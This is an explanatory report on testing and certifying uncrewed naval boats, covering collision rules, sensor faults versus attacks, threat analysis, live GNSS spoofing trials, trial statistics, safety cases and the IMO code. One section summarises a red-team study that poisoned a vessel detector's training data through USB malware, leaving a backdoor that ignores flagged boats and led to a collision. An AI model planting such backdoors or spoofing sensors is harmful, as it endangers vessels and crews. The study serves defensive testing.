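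Only about a foot of the USV's hull stood above the water, in three-foot waves. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, concluded that the operator of the pleasure boat could not easily have seen it, even though he had six decades of boating experience. His AIS and radar were off, which is legal on a boat of that size. AIS would have shown him the USV, but radar probably would not, because fibreglass reflects radar weakly.

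At 20 knots, the pleasure boat took three minutes to cover the last nautical mile. A pilot watching through working cameras might have used that time to move the USV or call on the radio. The USV could do very little by itself on Lake Erie, and the NTSB recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to what the vessel can do on its own.

### From a small error to the wrong action

The breakdown between programs that Reuters' source described could plausibly stall a boat, because one company may build the hull and engine controls while another supplies the autonomy software. In a hypothetical boat, the engine controller expects a speed order every half second. The autonomy software normally sends one in time, but needs 0.7 seconds when the radar shows many contacts. The controller treats the delay as a software crash and cuts the engine, so the boat stops in heavy traffic. If the controller instead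 repeated the last order, a real software crash would leave the boat running at the last ordered speed with nothing steering it. Each program can pass its own tests, because the fault lies in what the designers of one assumed about the other.

Operators make errors too, often by misjudging which protections are active. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the Coast Guard advises companies to explain how they will manage a trial's risks, especially when they have turned off collision avoidance. In the June accident, a physical switch that cut off the engine during towing would probably have prevented the capsize, whether a person or a program sent the command.

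The harbour-wall detector at Leixões, which found far fewer walls in windy weather, is an example of distribution shift. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) lists conditions that training data should cover: day, night and twilight, calm and rough seas, fair and stormy weather, empty and crowded screens, and shallow and deep water. Even the extremes alone make 48 combinations for each type of sensor. Training data may also include too few uncrewed boats, as the small share of USV pictures in the Duke study suggests. A detector trained mostly on ordinary ships might well miss a vessel like the SP-48, though nobody appears to have tested this.

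A boat can also follow its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing because the instructions left something out. On Lake Erie, the task was to stay near a point, and it didn't cover other vessels. The same problem could be worse for a hypothetical patrol boat told to keep a warship clearly visible on camera. Its operators expect it to watch from a distance, but when fog comes in, the software moves the boat closer to keep the picture clear, until the warship's crew have reason to think they are under attack.

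### Why the collision regulations are hard to program

Some rules in the 1972 international collision regulations translate easily into geometry. When two motor vessels in sight of each other are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. The other, called the stand-on vessel, keeps its course and speed so that its movements stay predictable. Two motor vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard, and an overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one ahead.

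A motor vessel must normally give way to a sailing vessel and to one whose nets or lines restrict its movement, whichever side the other vessel is on. In fog, when vessels cannot see one another, the give-way and stand-on roles no longer apply, and every vessel must proceed at a safe speed and avoid the others.

The regulations also require action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and they allow a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. An engineer has to replace these phrases with numbers. Suppose the software gives way when it predicts that another vessel will pass within half a nautical mile in the next 12 minutes. That may be sensible in open water, but in a busy strait the boat would constantly be giving way, and each turn could create a new conflict. A shorter limit would suit the strait but might leave too little time around a tanker, which can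 need miles to stop.

An experienced skipper also uses facts that aren't written in any rule. A trawler hauling in its net may stop without warning, and a ferry with its ramp coming up is about to leave the berth. Engineers can add such cases one by one, but only the ones they think of.

### A crossing with the wrong label

In this hypothetical encounter, a USV is heading north at 12 knots. A trawler with its net out is heading east at 4 knots and will reach the same point in 15 minutes. The USV has 3 nautical miles to go and the trawler has 1, so the trawler is 3.2 nautical miles away at an angle of

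arctan(1/3) ≈ 18 degrees

to the left of the USV's bow. If neither changes course or speed, the angle stays the same while the distance shrinks, which is the standard sign of a coming collision.

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) must give way to a trawler because the trawler is fishing, but the USV's camera software labels it as an ordinary motor vessel. An ordinary motor vessel in the trawler's position, with the USV on its starboard side, would have to give way, so the planner holds the USV's course, which is correct for that label. The trawler's crew also hold their course, as the rules require, so neither vessel gives way.

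| When the USV halves its speed | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes before the collision | 1.5 km |
| 3 minutes before | 310 m |
| Never | Collision |

The last-minute row is possible because the regulations require even a stand-on vessel to act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. Software that includes this duty can survive a wrong label, although 310 metres leaves little room for a second error. (The figures assume that the boat slows instantly.)

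The opposite mistake can also cause trouble. If the software labels an ordinary motorboat as a fishing vessel, both boats give way. The motorboat turns to pass behind the USV just as the USV slows down, which closes the gap the motorboat was aiming for.

### When several vehicles react to one another

The crossing rule works for two boats but can give conflicting instructions when there are three. Suppose three identical USVs approach the same point from directions 120 degrees apart. Each must give way to the boat on its starboard side and hold its course for the boat on its port side, but it cannot do both. If all three halve their speed, they still reach the point together. If all three turn to starboard, they pass one another as on a roundabout, but the software has to choose that solution, and it may have been tested with only two boats.

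Delays in shared data cause problems even when every boat follows the right rule. In another hypothetical case, boats travel in line at 20 knots, 50 metres apart, and each receives the position of the boat ahead every five seconds. If the leader stalls just after a report, the next boat can travel 51 metres before it receives another. Its own radar or camera should detect the stop sooner, but software that gives more weight to the shared position than to the boat's own sensors may ignore that warning. The July collision also involved a stalled boat and a moving one, but the published accounts do not describe what data the boats shared.

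### When a safe response does harm

Stopping or holding position is cautious on an empty lake, but it can create a hazard when other vessels are nearby. On Lake Erie, the NTSB judged that the USV became a hazard to navigation by holding position unwatched. Off California, a boat that had stopped became an obstacle, and the people in charge were still diagnosing the problem when the other boat arrived. Operators should perhaps tell the remaining boats to keep away before finding out why one has stopped.

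An underwater vehicle's usual emergency response is to surface. In April 2014, during the search for the missing airliner MH370, a Bluefin-21 AUV exceeded its depth limit of 4,500 metres after about six hours and surfaced by itself. The searchers lost much of the dive but kept the vehicle. Under an ice shelf, the same response can end the mission by trapping the vehicle against the underside of the ice. British researchers lost Autosub2 under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. The inquiry could not establish a single cause, but it considered one of the most likely to be an unintended abort command, which normally makes such a vehicle float up.

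A vehicle therefore needs different emergency responses for different surroundings, and it has to determine which surroundings it is in. That is hard when the fault has affected its position or sensors.

### Telling a fault from an attack

Wright points out that a sensor that fails outright is easy to spot, but one that degrades often passes its built-in tests because nobody has defined its condition as a failure. An experienced sailor may still recognise the cause, but uncrewed vessels are worse at this. In one of Wright's experiments, interference with a ship's heading sensor made the radar picture jitter and swing wildly, though the radar was working. Someone looking only at the display could easily have blamed the radar.

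| What the record shows | Ordinary cause | Hostile cause | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite fix disappears | A loose antenna cable | Jamming | Whether nearby vessels lost theirs too |
| The engine starts unexpectedly | A software fault or an operator's slip | A forged command | An authenticated log of who sent what |
| The camera picture slowly gets worse | Salt or ageing pixels | Malicious software that removes detail | A second camera with separate software |
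| The heading jumps | A failing compass | Interference | A second compass of another type |

The checks need equipment that a small boat may not have, so the owner often has to judge the cause by what usually happens in the area. Suppose that faults make a boat lose its satellite fix once every 200 hours. If jamming causes a loss once every 10,000 hours, as it might in quiet waters, only about 2% of the losses are due to an attack. If jamming causes one every 10 hours, the share is 95%. The same log entry would therefore probably be due to a fault in the first area and an attack in the second. These rates are invented, but the reasoning also suggests that an adversary who wanted to avoid blame would strike in waters where everyone expects a fault.

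Wright proposes training software on examples of each kind of degradation, including attacks, and comparing sensors with one another. How quickly a problem begins, and whether the sensor recovers, can also help identify the cause. But a new type of attack would be missing from the training data, and malicious software can imitate wear. Wright cites Stuxnet, the computer virus that made readings from centrifuges look normal while it was damaging them.

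After an accident on an uncrewed boat, investigators have no crew aboard to interview, so they rely mainly on recorded data. That data may be missing. The SP-48's video recording was off, and a boat's records may be lost if it sinks. Evidence can also be missing after accidents on crewed vessels. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* reports that several crew members of the cutter Winslow Griesser declined to speak to investigators, and that the cutter had no voyage data recorder.

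### An error near an armed opponent

The risk of escalation grows because the same boat can be harmless or a weapon, and an opponent would struggle to tell from a distance which is approaching. Corsairs have rescued soldiers and carried explosives into Bandar Abbas. The GARC is mainly a surveillance boat, but the Navy has also driven one with an explosive charge into the hull of the decommissioned USS Peleliu (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time*, 2026).

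If a surveillance GARC's throttle jammed open one nautical mile from a foreign frigate, the boat, traveling at 22 knots, could reach the ship in under three minutes. The boat would be heading straight for the frigate and silent on the radio, and boats of its type have carried explosives, so the captain might order the crew to fire. The boat's owner would see that a foreign warship had destroyed an unarmed vessel in international waters. Both accounts would be reasonable, and the evidence of the jammed throttle would have sunk with the boat.

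First reports in a war are also often wrong. When the tanker MKD VYOM was hit on 1 March 2026, observers initially thought the weapon was a projectile. The War Zone (2026) reported that by the next day the security firm Ambrey had attributed the attack to an Iranian USV. A government that must decide within the hour how to respond to the loss of a boat may have only such a first report to go on.

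An owner who loses an uncrewed vehicle is arguably less likely to escalate, because nobody has died. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he considered disproportionate. China and Iran have both returned uncrewed vehicles that they seized. The captain of a crewed frigate has much less reason for restraint, because he has people to protect and three minutes to decide how to respond.

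### The errors that crews make

People at sea also make fatal mistakes, and software would avoid some of them because it isn't subject to boredom or distracted by phone calls. In Texas, a pilot directing the Yangze 7 spent 39 minutes on a private phone call that ended about two minutes before the ship hit the Miss Peggy, killing one of its five crew. He had not known that the other vessel was there, according to the NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision*. In 2017, seven sailors died when the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship. The NTSB concluded that the destroyer was the give-way vessel in a crossing and that its bridge team failed to take early and substantial action, gCaptain reports. The basic crossing rule, which determines which vessel must give way, is among the easiest to program.

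Removing the crew also keeps sailors out of danger. In *Marine Colonel Who Led Mideast Combat Deployment Wants His Own Drone Boats* (Altman, 2026), a Marine colonel back from the Middle East says, "If the first thing you're putting through the breach isn't a robot, something's wrong." If the boat that stalled in July had carried sailors, the impact could have killed them. During the Peleliu exercise, a second GARC stayed close enough to film missiles hitting the ship, a job that no navy would give to a crewed boat. The Corsair described in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reached the downed soldiers without putting a boat crew at risk.

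The argument for autonomy is strongest where the alternative is to send people under fire. In ordinary traffic, autonomy shifts some human errors to people ashore rather than eliminating them, as the pilot on Lake Erie found, and people on nearby boats are still at risk. It is unclear whether USVs collide more or less often than crewed boats, because the US Navy does not appear to publish how many hours its boats run or how many accidents they have.

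## How are the weaknesses tested before deployment?

Nobody can test a boat against every jammer, decoy, fault and sea state it might meet, so developers combine methods that catch different failures. One example is the hypothetical surveillance boat from earlier, which patrols near a hostile coast, 3 km from a shipping lane. Before it sails, its developers define the conditions it has to handle, list the threats, run simulations and test the hardware with artificial signals. A red team, which plays the adversary with the owner's permission, then attacks the software, and the developers hold trials at sea. They keep looking for problems after release. Some of these steps have produced public results, but no navy appears to have published a failure rate for an autonomous boat.

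### Defining what the boat has to handle

The requirement that a boat "works without GPS" is too vague to test. Suppose the boat's planned route is 3 km from a shipping lane and the navy wants it to stay at least 1 km away, which leaves 2 km for navigation errors. If the inertial unit drifts by a nautical mile (1.85 km) per hour, the boat uses up that margin after about 65 minutes without a fix. The requirement could then be that the boat must head away from the lane after an hour without a satellite or radar fix. The developers set similar limits for waves, visibility, traffic and the length of a communications outage.

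Writing the limits down can expose gaps between teams' assumptions. The people who program the lost-link behaviour may assume that the boat has an accurate position, while the navigation team assumes that an operator will take over whenever the position is doubtful. Both assumptions fail under jamming. This step can't reveal conditions that nobody thought of, and it doesn't ensure that the boat can detect when it has left its limits. For example, a boat with a rule about fog may not apply it if the camera software classifies fog as empty sea.

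### Listing the threats to an underwater vehicle

In a threat analysis, developers work out who might attack a vehicle, what the attackers could reach and how much damage they could do. Nies, Wolsing and Bauer did this in *Threat Analysis for Novel Underwater Vehicles* for the Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM), a German civilian design for an uncrewed submersible tens of metres long. They knew of no earlier published analysis for a vehicle of this class.

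The threat assessment had five steps. The first was to model the system, meaning the vehicle, a control centre and the links between them, and the second was to profile the likely attackers. The model and profiles were then used to list threats, which were ranked by likelihood and impact. The last step was to check which components the worst threats would affect.

To find threats, they drew trees that start from a bad outcome and branch into the ways it could happen. One tree starts from an altered mission plan and branches by whether someone changed the plan before or during the mission, whether that person was an insider, and how an outsider could have gained access. MUM's operators may have good reasons to change the plan during a mission, so a malicious change might not look suspicious.

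The analysis produced eight priority threats.

| Threat | Example | Among the most serious |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised supplier | A bought-in part or program contains hidden malware | No |
| Malware in the guidance system | It interferes with steering and diving | Yes |
| Malware in the control centre | It alters mission plans | No |
| Tampered device in a basic module | Its firmware opens the internal network to an attacker | Yes |
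| Tampered device in the payload | A customer's equipment was already compromised | No |
| Physical access | Someone gets in through the communication buoy | No |
| Attack on the communication links | An intruder uses Wi-Fi at close range | Yes |
| Jamming or spoofing of sensors | False GNSS or AIS signals | Yes |

Nies and colleagues identified five critical components: the guidance system, control centre, external links, internal network and data management. The internal network, the least obvious of these, connects all the modules in a ring, so data can take another route if one connection breaks. But the ring also connects customers' equipment, which the manufacturer doesn't control, to the guidance system.

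The researchers based the ranking on their own judgement, before the project had settled many design details. For the critical components, they recommend at least level 2 of the four protection levels in an industrial security standard. That seems low, because their table of attackers lists level 3 or 4 for everyone except people who cause damage by accident.

The table of attackers also leaves out states, although Nies and colleagues say including them would strengthen the case for the top threats. The patrol boat's main opponent is a navy that can jam several links at once and send a ship to seize it. The patrol boat's developers could reuse the method, but they would have to re-rank the threats.

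### Suppliers, networks and maintenance

Much of the risk arises while the boat is in harbour. In *SoK*, a 2026 review of 1,899 studies of attacks on uncrewed vehicles, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh point out that crews often load mission plans over the same connections they use for maintenance. For example, a technician might plug a laptop into the patrol boat to install an update and load the route. If malware on the laptop moves one waypoint into foreign waters, the boat will steer there, and an anti-jam antenna won't prevent it.

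The standard protection is a digital signature on each file, which the boat checks before accepting the file. The signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't help if an attacker got into the supplier's systems and altered the software before the supplier signed it.

Wright thinks attacks on ship sensors will most likely come from insiders who introduce malware through updates. Such malware can stay dormant until a certain date or until the vessel reaches a certain position. If that position is in a distant strait, the vessel could pass every trial on its home range without triggering the malware.

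At sea, an intruder might get in through a satellite modem with outdated software or an exposed maintenance login. Backup links can add to the risk, because an attacker may jam the best-protected link so that the vehicle switches to one that checks commands less strictly. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh call this the "redundancy paradox". Developers can test for it by cutting each link in turn and sending an unauthenticated command over the link the vehicle switches to.

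A returning boat can infect the computers that download its data. If someone else has held it, they may also have added hardware. The US Navy would have had good reason to treat the underwater glider that China returned in 2016 as compromised until engineers had taken it apart.

The review is more useful as a list of possible attacks than as evidence of how often they happen at sea. Most of the studies concern aircraft, and few concern maritime systems. The reviewers selected nearly all the studies by title and abstract, and read only 16 doubtful ones in full during selection. They also had no access to classified military evaluations.

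### Simulation and the test bench

Simulation lets developers test the boat in dangerous encounters without endangering anyone. Ten thousand 20-minute encounters would take about 3,300 hours at sea, but a group of computers might simulate them overnight.

If ten factors, such as wave height, visibility and the number of ships, each have five possible values, there are about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) combinations. Testing 10,000 encounters covers at most about 0.1% of them. Engineers can cover every pair of values in a few dozen runs, but they may miss failures that need three conditions to coincide. The 2025 collision off California, for example, involved a stalled boat, another boat close by and a wave.

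A simulator also leaves out whatever its designers simplified or didn't know. Replaying recorded traffic, as the Duke researchers did with AIS tracks, gives more realistic ship movements, but recorded ships don't react. If the patrol boat turns the wrong way, a real trawler skipper might swerve or slow down, while a recorded trawler keeps its course and speed. Developers can test a simulator by checking whether it reproduces failures that have occurred at sea. According to Nies and colleagues, test environments exist for surface vessels but are only just emerging for extra-large underwater vehicles.

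Next, the developers place the boat's actual computer, satellite receiver and engine controller on a bench and connect them to the simulator. This hardware-in-the-loop testing can expose timing faults that do not appear in a pure simulation, such as an engine controller that shuts down because a speed order arrives 0.2 seconds late. Engineers can also test spoofing without transmitting anything. They feed the receiver a false position that drifts by 1 metre per second, check whether the state estimator follows it, and repeat exactly the same test after each fix.

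A bench test that feeds in signals by cable bypasses the antenna, so it can't show how well a directional array blocks a jammer. It also doesn't reproduce salt on the camera or the rolling of the hull. Developers may also tune their equipment to familiar tests. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh found that research on GNSS spoofing still relies heavily on two public collections of recorded signals. A receiver that performs well on both may still fail against a spoofer that behaves differently.

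### What Plymouth's red team found

In December 2023 the Plymouth group published a five-stage method for attacking a vessel's AI before an adversary does (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023, *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*). The testers agree with the owner on what they may attack, collect information about the system, try out attacks and judge how likely each one is. They then report their findings with suggested fixes, and test again once the owner has made changes.

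They tried the method on Bauza, the boat that later supplied the data for the sensor fusion trials. A camera-based program steered Bauza when the link to its operators failed. If the program detected nothing ahead, the boat continued its mission. If it detected an object, the boat stopped and waited for contact with its operators. A missed detection could cause a collision, and any visible object could keep the boat stopped.

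The most successful attack was on the training data. A USB device planted malware on a developer's computer, where it altered the images used to train the model and those used to check the finished version. The antivirus software in Windows 11 did not detect the malware. The resulting model worked normally except that it failed to recognise a vessel carrying a coloured flag. At sea, a boat running this model crashed into the flagged vessel. For dangerous tests, the researchers used Yellow Tin, a much smaller boat with the same software, and kept manual control of the throttle.

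Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss this sort of backdoor, because the model fails only when the flag is visible. The researchers built a program to search the training data for altered pictures. It found 71% of them, but 12% of the pictures it picked out were harmless. That share would probably be higher in a collection with fewer altered pictures.

Other attacks were less practical. The team could hide a boat from the detector by making small changes to a stored picture, but anyone able to alter the live camera feed could probably take over the autonomous vessel's computer by simpler means. A patch also hid a boat, but the team added it to the picture digitally. They considered theft of the model unlikely and did not test it.

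Some of the weaknesses found required no clever attack. The developers used software libraries with known faults, and updating the libraries would fix most of them. The program relied on one camera and had no defences against manipulated input. The marine station didn't list the program in its software records, so its staff could easily have missed a later security update.

Walter and colleagues call their method highly effective, but they judged their own work, without a second team or another method for comparison. They don't report how many runs they made, so the collision shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works. They also left out confidential findings and the results of any retesting. The system was an early prototype, and other systems may now have better protection.

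Unlike the earlier steps, a red team actively looks for a way to make the patrol boat fail. It can still miss attacks that its members don't think of or that the owner rules out. The Plymouth team, for instance, did not run a full conventional security test on the boat's computers and network.

### Live jamming in Norway

Most countries rarely allow anyone to transmit on satellite navigation frequencies, so open-air tests are hard to arrange. The largest open test is Jammertest, which Norwegian authorities hold every September on the island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland from the signals. The organisers also transmit over the sea for maritime participants, according to the European Space Agency article *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*.

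The Norwegian Coastal Administration, which doesn't make receivers, took three common models of ship receiver to Jammetest in 2023. Nyhamn, Sauter and Pettersen (2024) report in *Rapport etter Jammetest Andøya uke 38, 2023* that spoofing worked on all three in at least one scenario. When the organisers rebroadcast genuine satellite signals at higher power, the receivers quickly adopted the transmitter's position. Jamming beforehand made this easier but wasn't necessary. The receivers accepted a moving false position more readily than a stationary one.

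Jamming affected the receivers less when they could use both American GPS and Russian GLONASS satellites, as long as the jammer covered only one system. But the two systems use neighbouring frequencies in these receivers, so a broad or strong signal disrupted both. With a directional antenna array, a jammer had to come closer to knock the receivers out, as intended. Jamming from a mountain about 300 metres high also appeared more effective than jamming from ground level, which matters for a boat that might face a jammer on a cliff or an aircraft.

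The trial also caused confusion that a bench test would have avoided. Some jamming spread to frequencies outside the plan, and Nyhamn and colleagues needed spectrum measurements from Finnish researchers to interpret the results. The organisers also cut the maximum power to a tenth of the planned level for fear of damaging equipment, a concern an enemy would not have.

This is better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, but it comes from receivers inside a car, with their antennas on the roof. It doesn't show how an autopilot would have responded to the false positions, or whether a boat's other sensors would have detected the error.

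In *Jammertest* (2026), the event's organisers say that a laboratory can be "too clean, too synthetic", and that participants can return each year to check their fixes against the same interference. They want survival at the event to become a selling point. But ESA quotes the head of Jammertest as saying the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point, so a buyer would need to know which tests a product survived. The organisers don't collect information on the weaknesses of participants' equipment and rely on participants to publish their own findings. A company whose receiver failed has little reason to publish, so the public record probably makes the equipment look better than it is.

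Engineers have also tested equipment where real interference was already present. ESA's *Final Presentation RIPTIDE Phase 2* describes Black Sea trials of a backup system that measures distances to radio transmitters. Its position errors stayed below 10 metres under strong GNSS interference. That accuracy would be ample for the patrol boat, but the result comes from the project itself, and an enemy could jam or destroy the transmitters.

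### Naval exercises and makers' claims

A sea trial tests the vessel and its operators together, in real weather and around other boats. It can show, for example, that spray covers the camera, that an antenna loses its satellite in a steep turn, or that operators misread an alarm. One of the largest opportunities for such trials is REPMUS, a yearly exercise for uncrewed systems that the Portuguese Navy hosts. According to the European Defence Agency (2025), the 2025 edition included electronic jamming, dummy underwater mines and missions without GPS.

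Conditions at the REPMUS 2025 exercise were demanding but partly predictable. Defense-Aerospace's *Ukraine’s Navy Leads Opposing Force at REPMUS 2025 in Portugal* reports that the range ran jamming trials from 5 to 6 p.m. each day, so participants could prepare. Ukraine led the opposing force in several scenarios and brought tactics from combat. The Portuguese Navy declined to publish details for individual vehicles on security grounds.

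Odessa Journal's *Ukraine wins all 5 scenarios at NATO REPMUS 2025 Naval exercises*, citing the German newspaper FAZ, reports that the Ukrainian-led team won every scenario and that its Magura boats "sank" at least one frigate because the defenders' sensors didn't detect them. If the account is accurate, the exercise exposed a weakness in the defence of crewed ships. It doesn't show how well the Maguras cope with jamming.

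The companies that took their products to Portugal have disclosed more. Navy Leaders' *HavocAI Hails GPS-Denied Air-Sea Autonomy Milestone* (2025) relays a statement from HavocAI, an American maker of autonomous boats, about a test at the REPMUS site. The company says its boats and aircraft made multiple runs with GPS blocked and all of them "maintained mission performance". The statement gives no number of runs, position errors or definition of success. Observers from several countries watched, but none appears to have published a report.

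Another company, Astrolight of Lithuania, tested a laser link at REPMUS that is meant to resist jamming. Seapower (2025) reports that the link stayed stable and that no other participant's sensors detected it. However, the link ran between crewed naval ships, and keeping a laser pointed at its target is much harder from a small boat in waves.

These claims may well be true, but a navy can't use them to estimate how often its own boat will fail, because they don't include the number of attempts or a definition of failure.

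### What a clean record proves

Suppose the patrol boat completes 100 independent trial runs without a failure. If its true chance of failing is *p* per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03.

As a rule of thumb, if no test run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of test runs. A boat that passes 100 test runs could therefore still fail on 3% of its runs, which is about 11 failures a year at one run a day.

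If failures at sea occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of *T* hours without one is e^(−λT), which falls to 0.05 at *T* ≈ 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days of continuous running for one boat. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours, and with two it rises to about 6,300.

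| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 10 runs | 26% of runs |
| 30 runs | 10% of runs |
| 100 runs | 3% of runs |
| 26 hours | one per 9 hours |
| 3,000 hours | one per 1,000 hours |

The public trials look small by this measure. The maker of the Corsair reported more than 30 autonomous harbour transits in one exercise, but not whether all of them went well. Even if they did, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. REPMUS lasted 26 days, so even if a boat took part in every daily hour of jamming without failing, that would only be evidence that it fails less than about once per nine hours of jamming.

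A rate of one failure per 1,000 hours isn't especially safe. In a fleet of 100 boats that spend half their time at sea, it would mean a failure about every 20 hours. A boat that stops recording video is a smaller problem than one that enters a shipping lane, so developers should define failures by their consequences and count each kind separately.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. A hundred runs past the same two ships on the same calm afternoon provide much less evidence than a hundred spread over a year. Testing ten boats at once accumulates hours faster, but if they run the same software in the same place, one undiscovered flaw could affect all of them.

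### When the adversary chooses the conditions

Even 3,000 well-chosen hours support a conclusion only about conditions like those in the trials. The overall failure rate is an average:

overall rate = sum of (share of runs in each condition × failure rate in that condition).

The patrol boat might fail 80% of the time when the sun is low in the camera, a false ship appears on AIS and the link is jammed. If this combination occurs by chance in one run out of 1,000, it adds only 0.08 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and 100 trial runs have a 90% chance of never including it. An adversary who discovers the weakness can wait for evening, send the false AIS message and jam the link, and the boat will fail in 80% of those attacks.

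Running more random trials is a slow way to find a combination of conditions that causes failure. It is better to let the red team choose the conditions. It is also better to report results for each condition separately, because a good average can hide a terrible result in one of them. Even if the red team fails 100 times, that only puts an upper limit on how often the same team would succeed with the same methods. An enemy with more time or a captured copy of the software may do better.

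### When an update changes the boat

A software update also weakens the inference, because the 3,000 hours were run on the old version. If updates arrive every month, repeating the full test before the next one would take four or five boats running day and night. Refusing updates would leave the boat with its known security faults.

After an update, developers usually rerun a fixed set of earlier scenarios, including every past failure, in simulation and on the bench. This catches old faults that return but can miss new ones. If an update changes only the format of a status report, engineers may be able to show that it can't affect steering, and much of the old evidence remains useful. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to limit because retraining can change the model's response to any image. The harbour-wall detector at Leixões, for example, resisted altered images better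 after retraining but missed more walls in unaltered ones. A retest that covered only the attack would not have detected that decline.

*Jammertest* stresses that a fix for a weakness is worth much less until someone has validated it. But a yearly live jamming test can't keep up with monthly updates, so most versions would go to sea without one. Developers could reserve live tests for changes to the receiver, antenna or navigation software, and test other changes on the bench.

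### The safety case

No single test can show whether the boat is fit to sail, so developers can combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The main claim in the patrol boat's safety case might be that the boat won't enter the shipping lane out of control, and several smaller claims would support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
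|---|---|---|
| The boat notices a false satellite position | Bench tests and live spoofing | The enemy's signals resemble the test signals |
| It can leave the area without satellites | Sea trials with the receiver off | The current stays below 1 metre per second |
| It avoids ships when the link is down | Simulation and staged encounters | The camera recognises the vessels in this strait |
| Nobody has altered its software | Signature checks and supplier inspections | The suppliers' own systems are clean |

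A safety case makes it easier to see which claims a new fact undermines. If the navy learns that the current reaches 2 metres per second in spring, it knows which claim to re-examine. The approach also suits new technology, for which regulators have few detailed rules. For example, Nies and colleagues found no cyber security requirements for underwater vehicles in the standards they reviewed.

The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion. A thick, orderly document can then create more confidence than the evidence justifies. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because of a widespread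 assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway after decades of successful flying.

The conflict of interest remains, although defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that a checklist encourages the same complacency and makes its assumptions harder to see. A partial remedy is to pay an independent team to argue that the boat is unsafe, so that whoever approves it can read both arguments, and to state in advance which findings would stop the release.

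### Watching the boat after release

A fleet in service produces evidence faster than any trial. Twenty boats at sea for 200 hours each log 4,000 hours in a month, more than the 3,000-hour test. But its failures happen among real ships, so the owner should look for warning signs before an accident.

The owner can use the safety case to decide what to record. If the trials were based on a link failure every 50 hours and the boats have one every 10, the boats are operating outside the tested conditions. Other signs are larger gaps between predicted and measured positions, more low-confidence contacts and more operator interventions. Each record needs to include the software version, or the owner can't tell whether an update caused the change. After losing a boat, the owner should replace its keys and watch for anyone transmitting under its identity.

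A peacetime record with few failures may be misleading, because an adversary who has found a weakness has good reason to save it for a war. The records also tend to omit the worst failures, since a jammed boat may be unable to send its data and a sunk or captured one may never deliver them. A failure rate calculated only from boats that report back leaves these cases out, so a missing boat should count as a failure until someone can show otherwise.

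## Who decides that a vehicle is fit to deploy, and by what rules?

No single authority certifies that an uncrewed naval vessel is fit to sail. A new international code lets governments certify civilian autonomous ships but does not cover naval vessels. The navy that owns the hypothetical patrol boat decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the boat carries a weapon, lawyers must also determine whether the weapon is legal.

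| Decision | Who makes it | Does it apply to an armed naval boat? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil certificate | The country that registers the ship, or a body acting for it | No |
| Military acceptance | The navy that buys and operates the boat | Yes |
| Review of autonomy (US) | Senior Pentagon officials | Usually only if the boat can select its own targets |
| Legal review | Government lawyers | Yes |

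A boat can pass one of these and fail another. For example, a boat that reliably reaches its target may be unlawful if it can't distinguish a warship from a ferry. Even if it is lawful, it may hit a dinghy while leaving harbour.

### The civil code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous surface ships. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, Cyprus Mail reports in *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

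Under the code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), an autonomous ship should meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The owner first defines an "operational envelope", which covers the ship's capabilities and its limits, such as weather, traffic and communications coverage. The country of registration approves the design, reviews the tests and issues a certificate. A control centre ashore needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

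A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have chosen and tested beforehand. Under the chapter on fallback states, designers can decide whether the ship should stop, hold position or go home. They should show that the fallback avoids harm to people and other ships, and provide more than one if the risk assessment calls for it. Having more than one would suit the patrol boat, which can safely stop in some places but not where the current runs towards a shipping lane.

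If a ship loses communication after a security incident, it should enter a fallback state and be able to stay in it until a secure link returns. If an attacker takes over the control centre, a separate mechanism should disconnect the centre, and the ship should not reconnect until someone has confirmed the centre is secure. The code also asks for ways to detect cyber intrusion, and for a risk assessment that considers events affecting several systems at once. Jamming that cuts off both satellite positioning and the operators' link is one such event.

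Every ship under the code must have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary. A master ashore can't intervene through a jammed link, so during an attack the ship's safety depends on how well its fallback works. The code also requires ships to keep their logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Under such a rule, the investigators of the Lake Erie collision would have had more evidence.

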